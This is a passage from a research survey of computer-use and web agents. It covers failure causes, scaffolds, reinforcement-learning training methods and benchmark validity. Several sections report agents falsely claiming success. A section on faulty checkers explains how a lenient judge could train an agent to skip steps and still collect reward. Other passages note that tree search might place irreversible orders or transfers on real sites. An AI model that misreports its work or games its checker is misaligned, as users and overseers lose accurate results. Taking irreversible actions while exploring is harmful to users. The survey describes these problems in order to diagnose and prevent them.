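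Models with nearly equal scores also differed in how many subgoals they missed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks, about the same as Opus 5, but it missed 7% of the achievable subgoals while Opus 5 missed 14%. If the failed tasks were of typical length, Sol missed roughly a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 5 missed more than half. Sol tended to get closer to completing a task before failing than Opus 5 did.

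### Why a single cause can mislead

Suppose an agent misreads a postcode, enters the wrong one, saves it and reports success without checking. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the misreading is the cause because it came first, but a careful check at the end would also have prevented the failure. The number of failures attributed to a cause is therefore a poor estimate of how many would disappear if developers fixed that cause.

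Raters also find it hard to agree on causes. Dong and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two models' kappa was 0.71 on whether the recorded failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on what had caused it. Planning and verification failures are especially easy to confuse because raters have to judge whether an agent that repeats itself has detected the problem.

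Their judgements also depend on the records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 attempts and Claude on 13. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases in which the checker was wrong, down from 14.

One alternative is to record every problem in an attempt. Artificial Analysis did this for 1,567 failed attempts by ten models on another of its benchmarks, AA-AnalystAgent. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong idea early and kept defending it. This method avoids an arbitrary choice between causes, but it also counts mistakes that didn't affect the result.

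Removing a weakness and running the agent again shows more directly how much that weakness matters. Zheng and colleagues did this by having a person do SeeAct's grounding on live websites. They measured a 13-point gain, which means that better grounding alone would have prevented about a fifth of SeeAct's failures.

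## How much could be gained without training the model?

Developers can improve an agent by changing the scaffold around its model rather than the model itself. A new scaffold might have the model reason before each action, try several routes, or write code instead of clicking. In tests that kept the model fixed, these changes mostly raised success rates by 3 to 15 percentage points and occasionally by more than 25. Many also made agents slower and more expensive.

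### Reasoning before acting

*ReAct* (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning between actions. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, the best version completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best version that wrote only actions. On WebShop, where the model reasoned about what to explore, which options mattered and when to buy, it succeeded on 40.0% of requests. WebShop's own agent had reached 28.7% after imitation and reinforcement learning, but that agent used a different model.

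Many current models reason before they answer, and users can set how much they reason. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this setting on a 50-task sample of OSWorld. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort increased its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. It also cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds, although the model wrote more than twice as much. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, and needed 56 steps per task, compared with 33 at medium. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both settings but took twice as long at medium.

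### Ready-made routines

SteP, a 2024 web agent, gives the model hand-written sub-policies, instructions it can call on for common parts of a task. Agent Workflow Memory instead extracts reusable workflows from past attempts, so nobody has to write them.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) lists SteP at 33.5% on WebArena, compared with 15.0% for the paper's own simple GPT-4o agent. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show how much SteP's sub-policies contributed.

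### Tree search, step by step

Koh and colleagues wanted an agent to explore several routes before committing to one. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o looks at the request and the screenshots so far. It judges whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the way (0.5) or is failing (0). The average of 20 such judgements is the page's score.
2. The agent's model suggests a next action 20 times, and the scaffold keeps the five most common suggestions.
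3. The scaffold carries out each of the five on the actual site. It puts the resulting pages in a queue, ranked by the score of the page they came from.
4. It returns to the page at the front of the queue and repeats the process from there.
5. It stops when a page scores high enough or when it has examined 20 pages, and then goes to the best page it found.

One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the front page and got confused. With search, it abandoned routes that led nowhere and found the second product through the site's search box.

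With agents limited to five actions, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Allowing 30 actions without search gave only 19.8% on VisualWebArena, so a longer attempt helped less than exploring alternatives.

The gain from search depended heavily on how well pages were scored. On a sample of 200 tasks, GPT-4o completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with search when it judged each page once, and 37.0% when it judged each page 20 times. Scoring pages with the benchmark's own checker raised this to 43.5%, but the search still didn't reach a correct result on more than half of the tasks.

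### Actions that cannot be undone

The scaffold returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole environment and repeating the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position.

A self-hosted copy of a shop is easy to reset, but a user can't reset a real shop. If one branch of the search places an order, the order still stands when the agent moves on to the next branch. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that recognises such actions and keeps the search from trying them. This would make exploration safer, but the agent would then have to decide whether to place the order before seeing the result.

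### Choosing among complete attempts

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran ten complete attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the virtual machine. A model compared the screens before and after each action and wrote down what had changed. Another model then compared the ten accounts side by side and chose the best attempt.

With GPT-5, their agent, Agent S3, averaged 62.6% on OSWorld for single attempts and 69.9% with this selection.

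Comparing attempts side by side worked much better than rating each one separately. GPT-5 Mini scored 49.8% with single attempts, 50.4% when an adapted version of WebJudge rated each attempt separately, and 60.2% with side-by-side selection. Koh and colleagues also rated complete attempts separately, which may be why they gained less from choosing among them than from tree search.

Attempts must start from identical states and not affect each other. Separate virtual machines don't guarantee this if the agents share an online account. If the task is to send an email from a real account, ten attempts could send it ten times.

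### Letting agents write code

CoAct-1 divides a task between a model that writes scripts and one that uses the mouse and keyboard, with a third model deciding which should handle each part. Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, tested it on OSWorld with each way of acting alone and with both:

| Allowed actions | Office programs | Browser, email and media | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
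| Code only | 40.9% | 16.2% | 35.7% |
| Clicking and typing only | 43.5% | 58.8% | 50.7% |
| Both | 64.8% | 66.5% | 60.8% |

In browser, email and media programs, writing code was a poor replacement for clicking. In office programs, agents completed just over 40% of tasks with either method alone, but did much better with both. A script can change a whole spreadsheet at once, and the agent can still use the mouse for anything the script can't do.

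*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a third way of acting, through the accessibility tree. Its interface gives the model a shortened tree, accepts several actions at once and reports what changed. Like SWE-agent's commands, it suits the way a model works rather than the way a person does. Compared with CUA Driver, an existing interface that also offers all three methods, it raised the OSWorld scores of four recent models by 2.9 to 12.9 points and lowered the cost for all of them.

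Removing the accessibility tools reduced GPT-5.4's score from 65.6% to 62.8%. Removing screenshots and the mouse made no clear difference (the score was 66.1%). The results might differ for other models, since GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94%.

### Checking progress on long tasks

*LongHorizon-Harness* addresses two common failures, losing track of progress and falsely reporting success. A manager keeps a written record of the task and assigns one part at a time. An executor does that part without seeing the full history, and an auditor then inspects the files or the screen. The manager marks a part as complete only if the auditor confirms it.

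In one test, an agent had to use Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, to collect evidence about a video call. Without the manager and auditor, the agent kept trying the same unresponsive dialog for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With them, the manager recorded the failure, later executors worked on the missing evidence, and the score rose to 0.92.

Both versions used Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks require both clicking and typed commands, the addition raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the score from 69.7% to 77.2%. With the addition, the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Results got worse on some short analytical tasks, which fits with the method's limits, since an auditor can spot a wrong answer but can't give the model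 a skill it lacks.

### Time, steps and money

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they estimate would take a person under 30 seconds. On 39 OSWorld tasks, they timed Agent S2 (the predecessor of Agent S3) and GTA1, which proposes several actions at every step and has a model choose one. Calls to large models for planning, reviewing and judging took 87% of the time in Agent S2 and 97% in GTA1. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to process a growing history.

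They also worked out a short human route for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and used it to score efficiency:

efficiency score = average of (success × human steps / agent steps) × (1 − average steps in failed attempts / step budget)

If a person needs 6 steps and a successful agent takes 12, the agent gets half credit for the task. If its failed attempts use half the step budget on average, its total score is halved again. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6% on efficiency.

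The success rate divided by the efficiency score is 2.7. Abhyankar and colleagues describe this as taking 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, which isn't quite right because the efficiency score also includes the penalty for slow failures. Their figure rises to 4.3 if all the actions a person could take from the same screenshot count as one step in the human route. Spreadsheet tasks, for instance, needed an average of 13.2 actions but only 4.5 steps when grouped this way.

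Grouping actions saves time. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions at once and 183 seconds when it had to look at the screen after each one. It scored 91.6% in both cases.

Making the computer respond faster increased the total time per task from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, even though it cut the environment's own processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds. Screenshots arrived before the programs had finished reacting. After opening "Save As", for example, the agent saw no dialog and had to request another screenshot.

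Extra attempts are expensive. A single Agent S3 attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72, so ten cost about $7.20 before any judging, for a gain of 7.3 points. Changing the model can be much more cost-effective. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score in about the same time, at $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. Such differences are one reason some researchers want to compare agents at equal cost.

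### Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

If scaffolds only made up for weak models, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Several teams tested the same addition with a weaker and a stronger model:

| Addition and test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B: 7.6% to 16.7% | GPT-4o: 18.9% to 26.4% |
| Tree search, WebArena | Llama 3 70B: 7.6% to 10.1% | GPT-4o: 15.0% to 19.2% |
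| Choosing among ten attempts, OSWorld | GPT-5 Mini: 49.8% to 60.2% | GPT-5: 62.6% to 69.9% |
| *LongHorizon-Harness*, 17 game tasks, average score | Qwen 3.7-Plus: 0.52 to 0.73 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.68 to 0.81 |

The stronger model gained in all four comparisons, but the weaker one gained more in three of them. On the game tasks, Qwen with the addition beat Opus without it. With the addition, Opus used a third fewer tokens, while Qwen used about three times as many, probably because it needed more rounds of correction.

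Putting a better model into the same scaffold often helped at least as much. Replacing o4-mini with o3 as CoAct-1's planner raised its score from 43.4% to 60.8%, a larger gain than from letting the agent write code as well as click. Agent S2 scored 34.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41.4% with Gemini 2.5, both within 50 steps. It later scored 48.8% with GPT-5 within 100 steps.

Some parts of a scaffold came to hurt performance. Agent S2 had a separate planner that divided each task into subgoals for another model to carry out. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, GPT-5's score rose from 48.8% to 57.9% and the time per task fell by more than half. They argue that newer models can plan as they go, and that fixed subgoals may be out of date by the time the agent reaches them. Adding a coding tool then raised the score to 62.6%.

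Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single model. Running GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex instead of a simple scaffold raised its score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low reasoning effort, but lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort. The drop amounts to about four of the 50 tasks, so it may be due to chance.

OSWorld results suggest that a later model can nearly erase an elaborate scaffold's advantage within months. In December 2025, Agent S3 reached 72.6% using two models and ten attempts. Three months later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in a single attempt without such a scaffold.

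Better tools still helped in late 2026, though the strongest models could benefit only slightly. With GPT-6 Astra on *OSWorld 2.0*, the interface by Wang and colleagues raised the partial score from 68.8% to 72.4%, but the share of tasks fully completed rose only from 31.5% to 32.4%, or about one extra task. Giving a model code, readable information about the screen and independent checks has therefore remained useful for longer than replacing its planning, which helped only briefly.

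## Which training methods raised success rates?

Training small open models often raised their success rates more than giving them a new scaffold did. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers raised such models' success rates from about 5% to over 40% on WebArena-Lite and from 18% to 67% on a set of phone shopping tasks. In most of these projects, the model first imitated demonstrations, then attempted tasks itself and learned from an evaluation of each attempt.

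### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a model to give high probability to the actions in a set of demonstrations. It minimises

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a_t | i, h_t),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, i is the instruction, h_t is the history up to step t, and a_t is what the demonstrator did next. If the model gives the demonstrator's click a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30.

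The loss covers only situations that the demonstrators reached. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and then never recovers, because it has no examples of recovery. In a 30-step task, it wastes an average of 4.2 steps, compared with 0.3 if it recovered immediately. In a 60-step task, it wastes 15.2, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wasted steps. Researchers call these compounding errors.

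*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone agent, trained by imitation, that was asked to find out what was on In-N-Out's menu. It pressed the voice input button by accident and was still on that screen when it ran out of steps. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that web agents trained by imitation overused "Scroll Down" when reading tables and got stuck in loops.

Most recordings also leave out why the person chose each action. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pilot study that added explanations to recordings afterwards, which failed because nobody could reconstruct what the person had been thinking. The company then had people speak their thoughts aloud as they worked. It recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to work out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. The novices' recordings should help with compounding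 errors, since they include mistakes and recoveries.

A stronger model can supply demonstrations more cheaply. *OpenWebRL* (2026) first trained small models on a modest number of attempts by a stronger open model, then let them practise on live websites. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a larger open model, GLM-5.2. The smaller model's score rose from 26.4% to 38.5% on Online-Mind2Web but fell from 18.2% to 17.2% on OSWorld.

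### Keeping only successful attempts

The simplest way for a model to learn from practice is filtered behaviour cloning. The model attempts many tasks, a checker discards the failed attempts, and the model trains on the rest as if they were human demonstrations. *WebGym* (2026) applied this method repeatedly to Qwen3-VL-8B and raised the model's success rate on WebGym's own test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

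Filtered cloning treats every action in an attempt alike. The model copies any pointless detours in a successful attempt, and the filter discards any good steps in a failed one. A model that rarely succeeds also has few examples to learn from. On WebArena-Lite, Qi and colleagues found that filtered cloning raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only from 20.6% to 23.0%. DigiRL and WebRL both estimate which individual actions helped.

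### How DigiRL practised on phones

DigiRL trains a phone agent on instructions from Android in the Wild, such as "Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry". It starts from AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on recordings from that dataset. The agent sees the last two screenshots and practises on up to 64 emulated phones at once, with real websites. The training works like this:

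1. In the offline phase, the starting model makes about 500 attempts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether each succeeded, which gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent trains on these stored attempts.
2. In the online phase, the updated agent makes about 1,000 more attempts, and training continues as they come in.
3. Two small networks learn to predict success. One estimates the agent's chance of success from the instruction alone, and the other estimates it from the current screen.
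4. The first estimate picks out useful attempts. If the agent had a 20% chance on a task and succeeded, the attempt scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A success on a task with a 90% chance scores only 0.1. Training uses the highest-scoring attempts, so the focus moves to harder tasks as the agent improves. This is the curriculum.
5. The second estimate picks out useful actions within those attempts, and the agent trains on these with the ordinary cloning loss.

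For any action before the last, the score in step 5 is

A_t = w + (1 − w) × (V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)).

V is the estimated chance of success from a given screen. The weight w is zero if the attempt failed. If it succeeded, w at step t is λ^(H−t), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 and H is the last step, so later actions get more credit. An action counts as useful if its score is above 1/H.

In a failed ten-step attempt, one tap might raise the estimated chance of success from 0.30 to 0.45. That tap scores 0.15, above the 0.10 threshold, so the agent could still learn from it, but only if step 4, which favours successful attempts, kept this one.

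| Agent | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V in a phone scaffold, AppAgent | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoUI, the starting model | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| CogAgent, a much larger cloned model | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| Filtered cloning, stored attempts only | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, stored attempts only | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning with fresh attempts | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL with fresh attempts | 71.9% | 67.2% |

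DigiRL raised the success rate on web shopping tasks from 17.7% to 67.2%. About 40 of those 49.5 points came from filtered cloning, in which the agent makes fresh attempts and trains on the successful ones. The value estimates and curriculum added the remaining 9.4 points, or about nine of the 96 test tasks. They added a similar amount on the general tasks, so their benefit is probably real.

Bai and colleagues tested DigiRL by changing one part at a time. Training the value estimates as yes-or-no predictions instead of by regression improved performance by around 12%. Scoring individual actions added about another 12%, and the curriculum sped up learning by around 25%. Compared with cloning, DigiRL reduced failures to recover from mistakes more consistently than any other kind of failure.

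Training on fresh attempts mattered partly because websites change. In tests between 7 and 11 June 2024, the success rate of an agent trained on attempts from 1 to 3 June gradually fell, while that of a copy that kept training held steady.

Gemini judged the agent's attempts both in training and in the final test, which could have inflated the scores. The effect was probably small, because a comparison with human judges found an average difference of only 2.8%. The tasks were narrow, though, because many shopping requests differ only in the shop and the product. The test therefore shows that the agent learned a routine well, but not that it could use a phone generally.

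### WebRL's tasks made from failures

WebArena comes with few tasks to practise on. Qi and colleagues had about 1,000 training instructions with demonstrations, which they considered far too few for a strong agent. WebRL therefore generates its own. After cloning the demonstrations, it repeats these steps in eight phases:

1. The agent attempts the current tasks. A trained reward model reads the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, and predicts YES or NO.
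2. A language model writes new instructions based on the tasks the agent failed.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success on each new task. WebRL keeps those between 5% and 75%, and GPT-4o removes any that the sites can't support.
4. The agent trains on its attempts, with a limit on how far it may move from its previous version.
5. It also retrains on some of its earlier successes, so that it doesn't forget them.

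Some new tasks are harder than the originals, and others are easier or clearer. For example, when the agent failed to read a quantity from a sales report, one new version specified that the report should use yearly intervals. After succeeding at that version, the agent was better prepared for the original task.

The limit in step 4 is built into the loss:

L(θ) = average of (β log(π_θ(a) / π_ref(a)) − A)²

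Here π_ref is the agent from the previous phase, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual choice. The loss for an action reaches zero when its new probability equals the old one times e^(A/β). If A = 0.5 and β = 1, that factor is 1.65. If β = 0.1, it is 148, so a few lucky attempts could greatly change the agent's behaviour. In the experiments, a very small β caused the model to fit recent data too closely. A large β limited its improvement, unless it was also retraining on old successes.

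In a one-phase test, retraining on past successes worked best when it was limited to moderately predictable actions, to which the agent gave a typical probability of 50% to 95% per token. The agent scored 31.5% with this filter, 29.1% with no filter, 27.9% with only the most predictable actions and 23.0% with only the least predictable ones.

| Training, tested on WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1, 8B | GLM-4, 9B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
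|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Filtered cloning | 23.0% | 24.8% | – |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% | – |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained with WebRL beat a model almost nine times its size that was trained only to imitate demonstrations. Qi and colleagues also emphasise its lead over GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 17.6% with a simple prompt. That comparison overstates the advantage of training over prompting, because WebPilot, which prompted GPT-4o within a more elaborate scaffold, had reached 37.2% on the full WebArena.

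All the main parts of WebRL proved necessary. The agent got worse from phase to phase if it wasn't retrained on old successes. When it was given no new tasks, it improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. The researchers also attribute DigiRL's lower result to a lack of new tasks, since DigiRL practises on a fixed list, many of which were too hard for the agent to get any reward.

The reward model classified 80% of attempts correctly, compared with 71% to 73% for GPT-4. An agent can evidently learn despite this error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but the agent would learn something false from consistent ones.

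### Search, preferences and milestones

Tree search can also produce training data. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B explore several actions at each page of a restaurant booking site. They scored each action by combining the model's own rating with the success rate of the attempts that followed from it. Then they paired better and worse actions from the same page and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the better ones.

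Agent Q raised the success rate from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of collecting data, and to 95.4% when the trained agent could also search during the test. These figures are for one type of task on one site, so they are weak evidence of performance on the web in general. Like other forms of tree search, Agent Q has to undo actions, and Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes made while exploring real sites could be risky in tasks such as bank transfers.

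A reward for partial progress can help when full successes are rare. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each task into milestones. Their method, MiRA, trains a network P to estimate progress from 0 to 1 and changes the reward for each step to

r′_t = r_t + α × (P(s_(t+1)) − P(s_t)).

If progress rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent earns 0.3α. If progress then falls back to 0.3, the agent loses the same amount, so it can't collect reward by going back and forth. The strict form of this method provably leaves the best strategy unchanged. MiRA departs from that form, and the researchers state that the guarantee doesn't apply. They found that giving progress too much weight lowered the success rate.

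The milestones were useful but imperfect. Of the attempts that met every milestone, 79% succeeded, but 40% of the successful attempts missed at least one. An agent might have missed a milestone by taking another valid route, for example.

MiRA raised Gemma3-12B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%. The MiRA paper lists WebRL at 38.8%, but the WebRL paper reports results between 42.4% and 49.1%. The scores therefore show that MiRA's milestones achieved a similar result with a different small model, not that they beat WebRL's approach.

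### Comparing attempts at the same task

DigiRL and WebRL train extra networks to estimate how well the agent should have done. Group-relative policy optimisation avoids this by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. Each attempt gets the advantage

A_j = (r_j − μ) / σ,

where r_j is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

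Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Rarer successes have a larger effect, so a single success in eight attempts would get +2.65.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. The table shows how often a group of eight contains both outcomes, assuming independent attempts:

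| Agent's chance of success on the task | Groups with something to learn from |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

On a task with a 1% success rate, more than nine in ten groups of attempts are wasted, and each attempt on a real computer can take minutes, so the choice of tasks matters a lot. WebRL's range of 5% to 75% was designed for a different algorithm, but it excludes the tasks that would waste the most attempts.

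Most projects start with cloning, partly because a model that can't yet use the site gets almost no successes to learn from. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained web agents only on whether each attempt had succeeded. They compared versions with and without a cloning stage and concluded that this stage was important.

Wang, Wu and colleagues used two methods to deal with groups of attempts that all earn the same reward. When a task keeps producing identical results, their system makes up to three times as many attempts and picks a group with mixed rewards. It also gives a failed attempt up to 0.1 points for the checks it passed.

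Even this small amount of partial credit can have a large effect, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight failed attempts passed three of four checks and the others passed one each, the best attempt would get a reward of 0.075 and the others 0.025. The best attempt's advantage would then be +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. This gives the agent a direction to improve in, but training pushes as hard towards a slightly better failure as towards a success. Removing the partial credit in the paper's tests lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 51.2.

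### Training one model for screens and code

Most of the projects above trained a model for web pages or phones, but ByteDance's UI-TARS models are meant to control any graphical interface. A single model reads the screen, reasons and chooses the action. The company trained the first versions on internet tutorials, published recordings and its own demonstrations.

UI-TARS-2 adds a cycle in which the model produces much of its own training data. The model first trains on a broad collection of text and recordings, then imitates good attempts, and finally uses reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The resulting model makes new attempts. The good ones are added to the examples for imitation, the rest are added to the broad collection, and the cycle repeats. ByteDance ran several thousand Windows, Ubuntu and Android virtual machines for this.

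ByteDance's model scored 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, 73.3% on AndroidWorld, 50.6% on Windows Agent Arena and 47.5% on OSWorld. These were strong results for September 2025, though leading general models later passed 80% on OSWorld. ByteDance changed the data, the algorithm and the tools together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

The company also reports that reinforcement learning on general reasoning problems made UI-TARS-2 a better agent. With access to a terminal, the model scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that some of what it learned applies to both screens and code, although its general training had covered much more than graphical tasks.

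OpenAI said it trained CUA with supervised learning to read screens and click accurately, then with reinforcement learning to reason and correct errors. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training tasks or results for each stage, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training produced CUA's scores.

In software engineering, a project's tests can supply the reward. SWE-Gym turned real Python issues into tasks with working tests, and its developers trained agents on the successful attempts. SWE-RL instead rewarded a patch for its similarity to the programmer's fix. Not having to run tests makes it practical to use a great deal of public code, but, like Mind2Web's scoring, this reward undervalues correct solutions that differ from the reference. For example, SWE-agent's patch for the Requests library passed the tests with a different solution from the programmer's, and a similarity score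 would have given it less credit.

### Generated computers and tasks

By 2026, the main shortage was environments with reliable checkers. Several projects used language models to build such environments. CUA-Gym generates each task together with its starting state and reward, while Gym-Anything turns existing software into practice environments.

WildAWM, the system by Wang and colleagues, generates an entire personal computer with a history. It works like this:

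1. A coding agent running GLM-5.2 invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing plans.
2. It simulates the person's life day by day, adding messages, orders and files. By the last day, the average computer has about 172,000 database records and 50 local files.
3. It writes a task that requires clicking, typed commands and calls to online services, along with a program to check the result.
4. Agents built on three open models attempt the task six times, three of them with a hint.
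5. The task goes into the training set only if it passes five quality tests.

In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. The agent has to find the owner's approval in a chat, compare three files with a script, put the right product in a shopping basket, write a note and message a colleague. Two of the products have the same listed specifications, so the agent has to check the photos to find the one the user wants, which is white with a digital display.

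The quality tests check that:

- the program, a language model and an agent that inspects the computer all reach the same verdict on all six attempts
- the program doesn't accept the computer's starting state as a success
- at least one attempt succeeds
- at least one of the three attempts without a hint fails
- the inspecting agent keeps to its verdict when someone tells it the opposite

This process produced 341 tasks. The researchers used 100 for imitating GLM-5.2, 208 for reinforcement learning and 33 for testing. They then tested two trained models on eight outside benchmarks, four of which appear here:

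| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | After training | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | After training | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.4 | 45.7 | 69.6 | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| WebArena | 30.1 | 39.8 | 53.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 18.2 | 22.5 | 33.2 | 49.2 | 62.5 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | 0.9 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Average of all eight | 21.8 | 30.0 | 42.8 | 53.4 | 63.2 |

Training on only about 300 tasks raised both models' average scores, and the larger model matched GLM-5.2 on WebArena. Even after training, the smaller model failed almost completely on the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

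Imitation and practice both raised success rates. Without the imitation stage, the larger model averaged 48.1, gaining about half as much as it did with both stages. Wang and colleagues cite a CUA-Gym model of similar size that scored 62.1 on OSWorld-Verified and 44.5 on WebArena. That model did better than theirs on desktop tasks and worse on web tasks, but the two ran in different scaffolds.

### Do the gains carry over to new sites?

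The early experiments don't show whether trained agents can handle unfamiliar sites. WebRL trained and tested its agents on the same five sites, and DigiRL drew its training and test instructions from the same two groups of tasks. DigiRL's agent did slightly better on the test instructions for general tasks than on the training ones, so it hadn't just memorised individual requests. But an agent can handle a new request on a familiar site and still fail on an unfamiliar one.

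WildAWM's results are better evidence, since training on generated computers improved both models on all eight outside benchmarks. The web tests may have been partly familiar to the models, though, because the generated computers include 15 imitation websites, one of them a shop modelled on Amazon, and Online-Mind2Web uses popular real sites. The larger model's 16-point gain on OSWorld-Verified is more persuasive because that test uses different desktop programs.

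Agents that learn by writing notes instead of changing the model have done less well. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past attempts, on four sites from WebArena Verified. The agents later solved 3.5% to 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, but most ended at or below their starting score on tasks they hadn't practised. On the forum site, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 55.6% to 48.1%.

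These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 tasks. If so, the larger model lost just two. The results are still a reason not to measure improvement on tasks the agent has practised. A note about how one failure was fixed may not help with another task, and may even mislead the agent.

### What a faulty checker teaches

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at earning its reward, which helps the user only if the reward matches the task. In WebShop (2022), for example, this training raised the agent's average reward but slightly lowered its success rate.

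Agents can also earn rewards from model judges without completing the task. WebRL's reward model receives the list of actions but only the final page. In the address change described at the start, an agent that stops before pressing "Save" leaves a page that looks correct. If the judge regularly accepted such attempts, training would teach the agent to skip saving.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested how easily bad records get past an automatic evaluation. Their tasks involve information that changes midway, such as a clinic appointment that moves to another location. Of 39 deliberately corrupted attempts made by outsiders, simple log checks caught 4, while their own, much more thorough system caught 25. Each of the 14 it missed would be a wrong reward if developers used the system for training. Kadu and colleagues didn't train an agent on these attempts, so their result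 doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit such errors.

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured more directly how bad tasks and checkers affect training. They removed one quality test at a time, generated new training data without it, and trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate attempts at the resulting tasks.

| Training data | Average on three outside benchmarks | Generated test tasks |
|---|---|---|
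| No training | 29.5 | 0.4 |
| All five quality tests | 35.3 | 21.6 |
| Without agreement between judges | 28.8 | 3.8 |
| Without checking the starting state | 31.1 | 3.1 |

Without the requirement that the judges agree, training did not improve results on the outside benchmarks. Results on individual benchmarks were erratic, and the model did better on OSWorld without the requirement (19.6 compared with 17.2). But the drop on the generated tasks is too large to dismiss. The same number of examples produced a much weaker agent when nobody had verified the checkers.

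## How far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark's success rate measures a skill only if the benchmark has what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the tasks if and only if it has the skill. Outcome validity means that the checker passes an attempt if and only if the attempt completed the task.

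The address change described at the start could fail either condition. If the shop's database already held the new address, an agent could pass by doing nothing, so the task would be invalid. If the checker read the screen instead of the database, it would pass an agent that never pressed "Save".

### Credit for doing nothing

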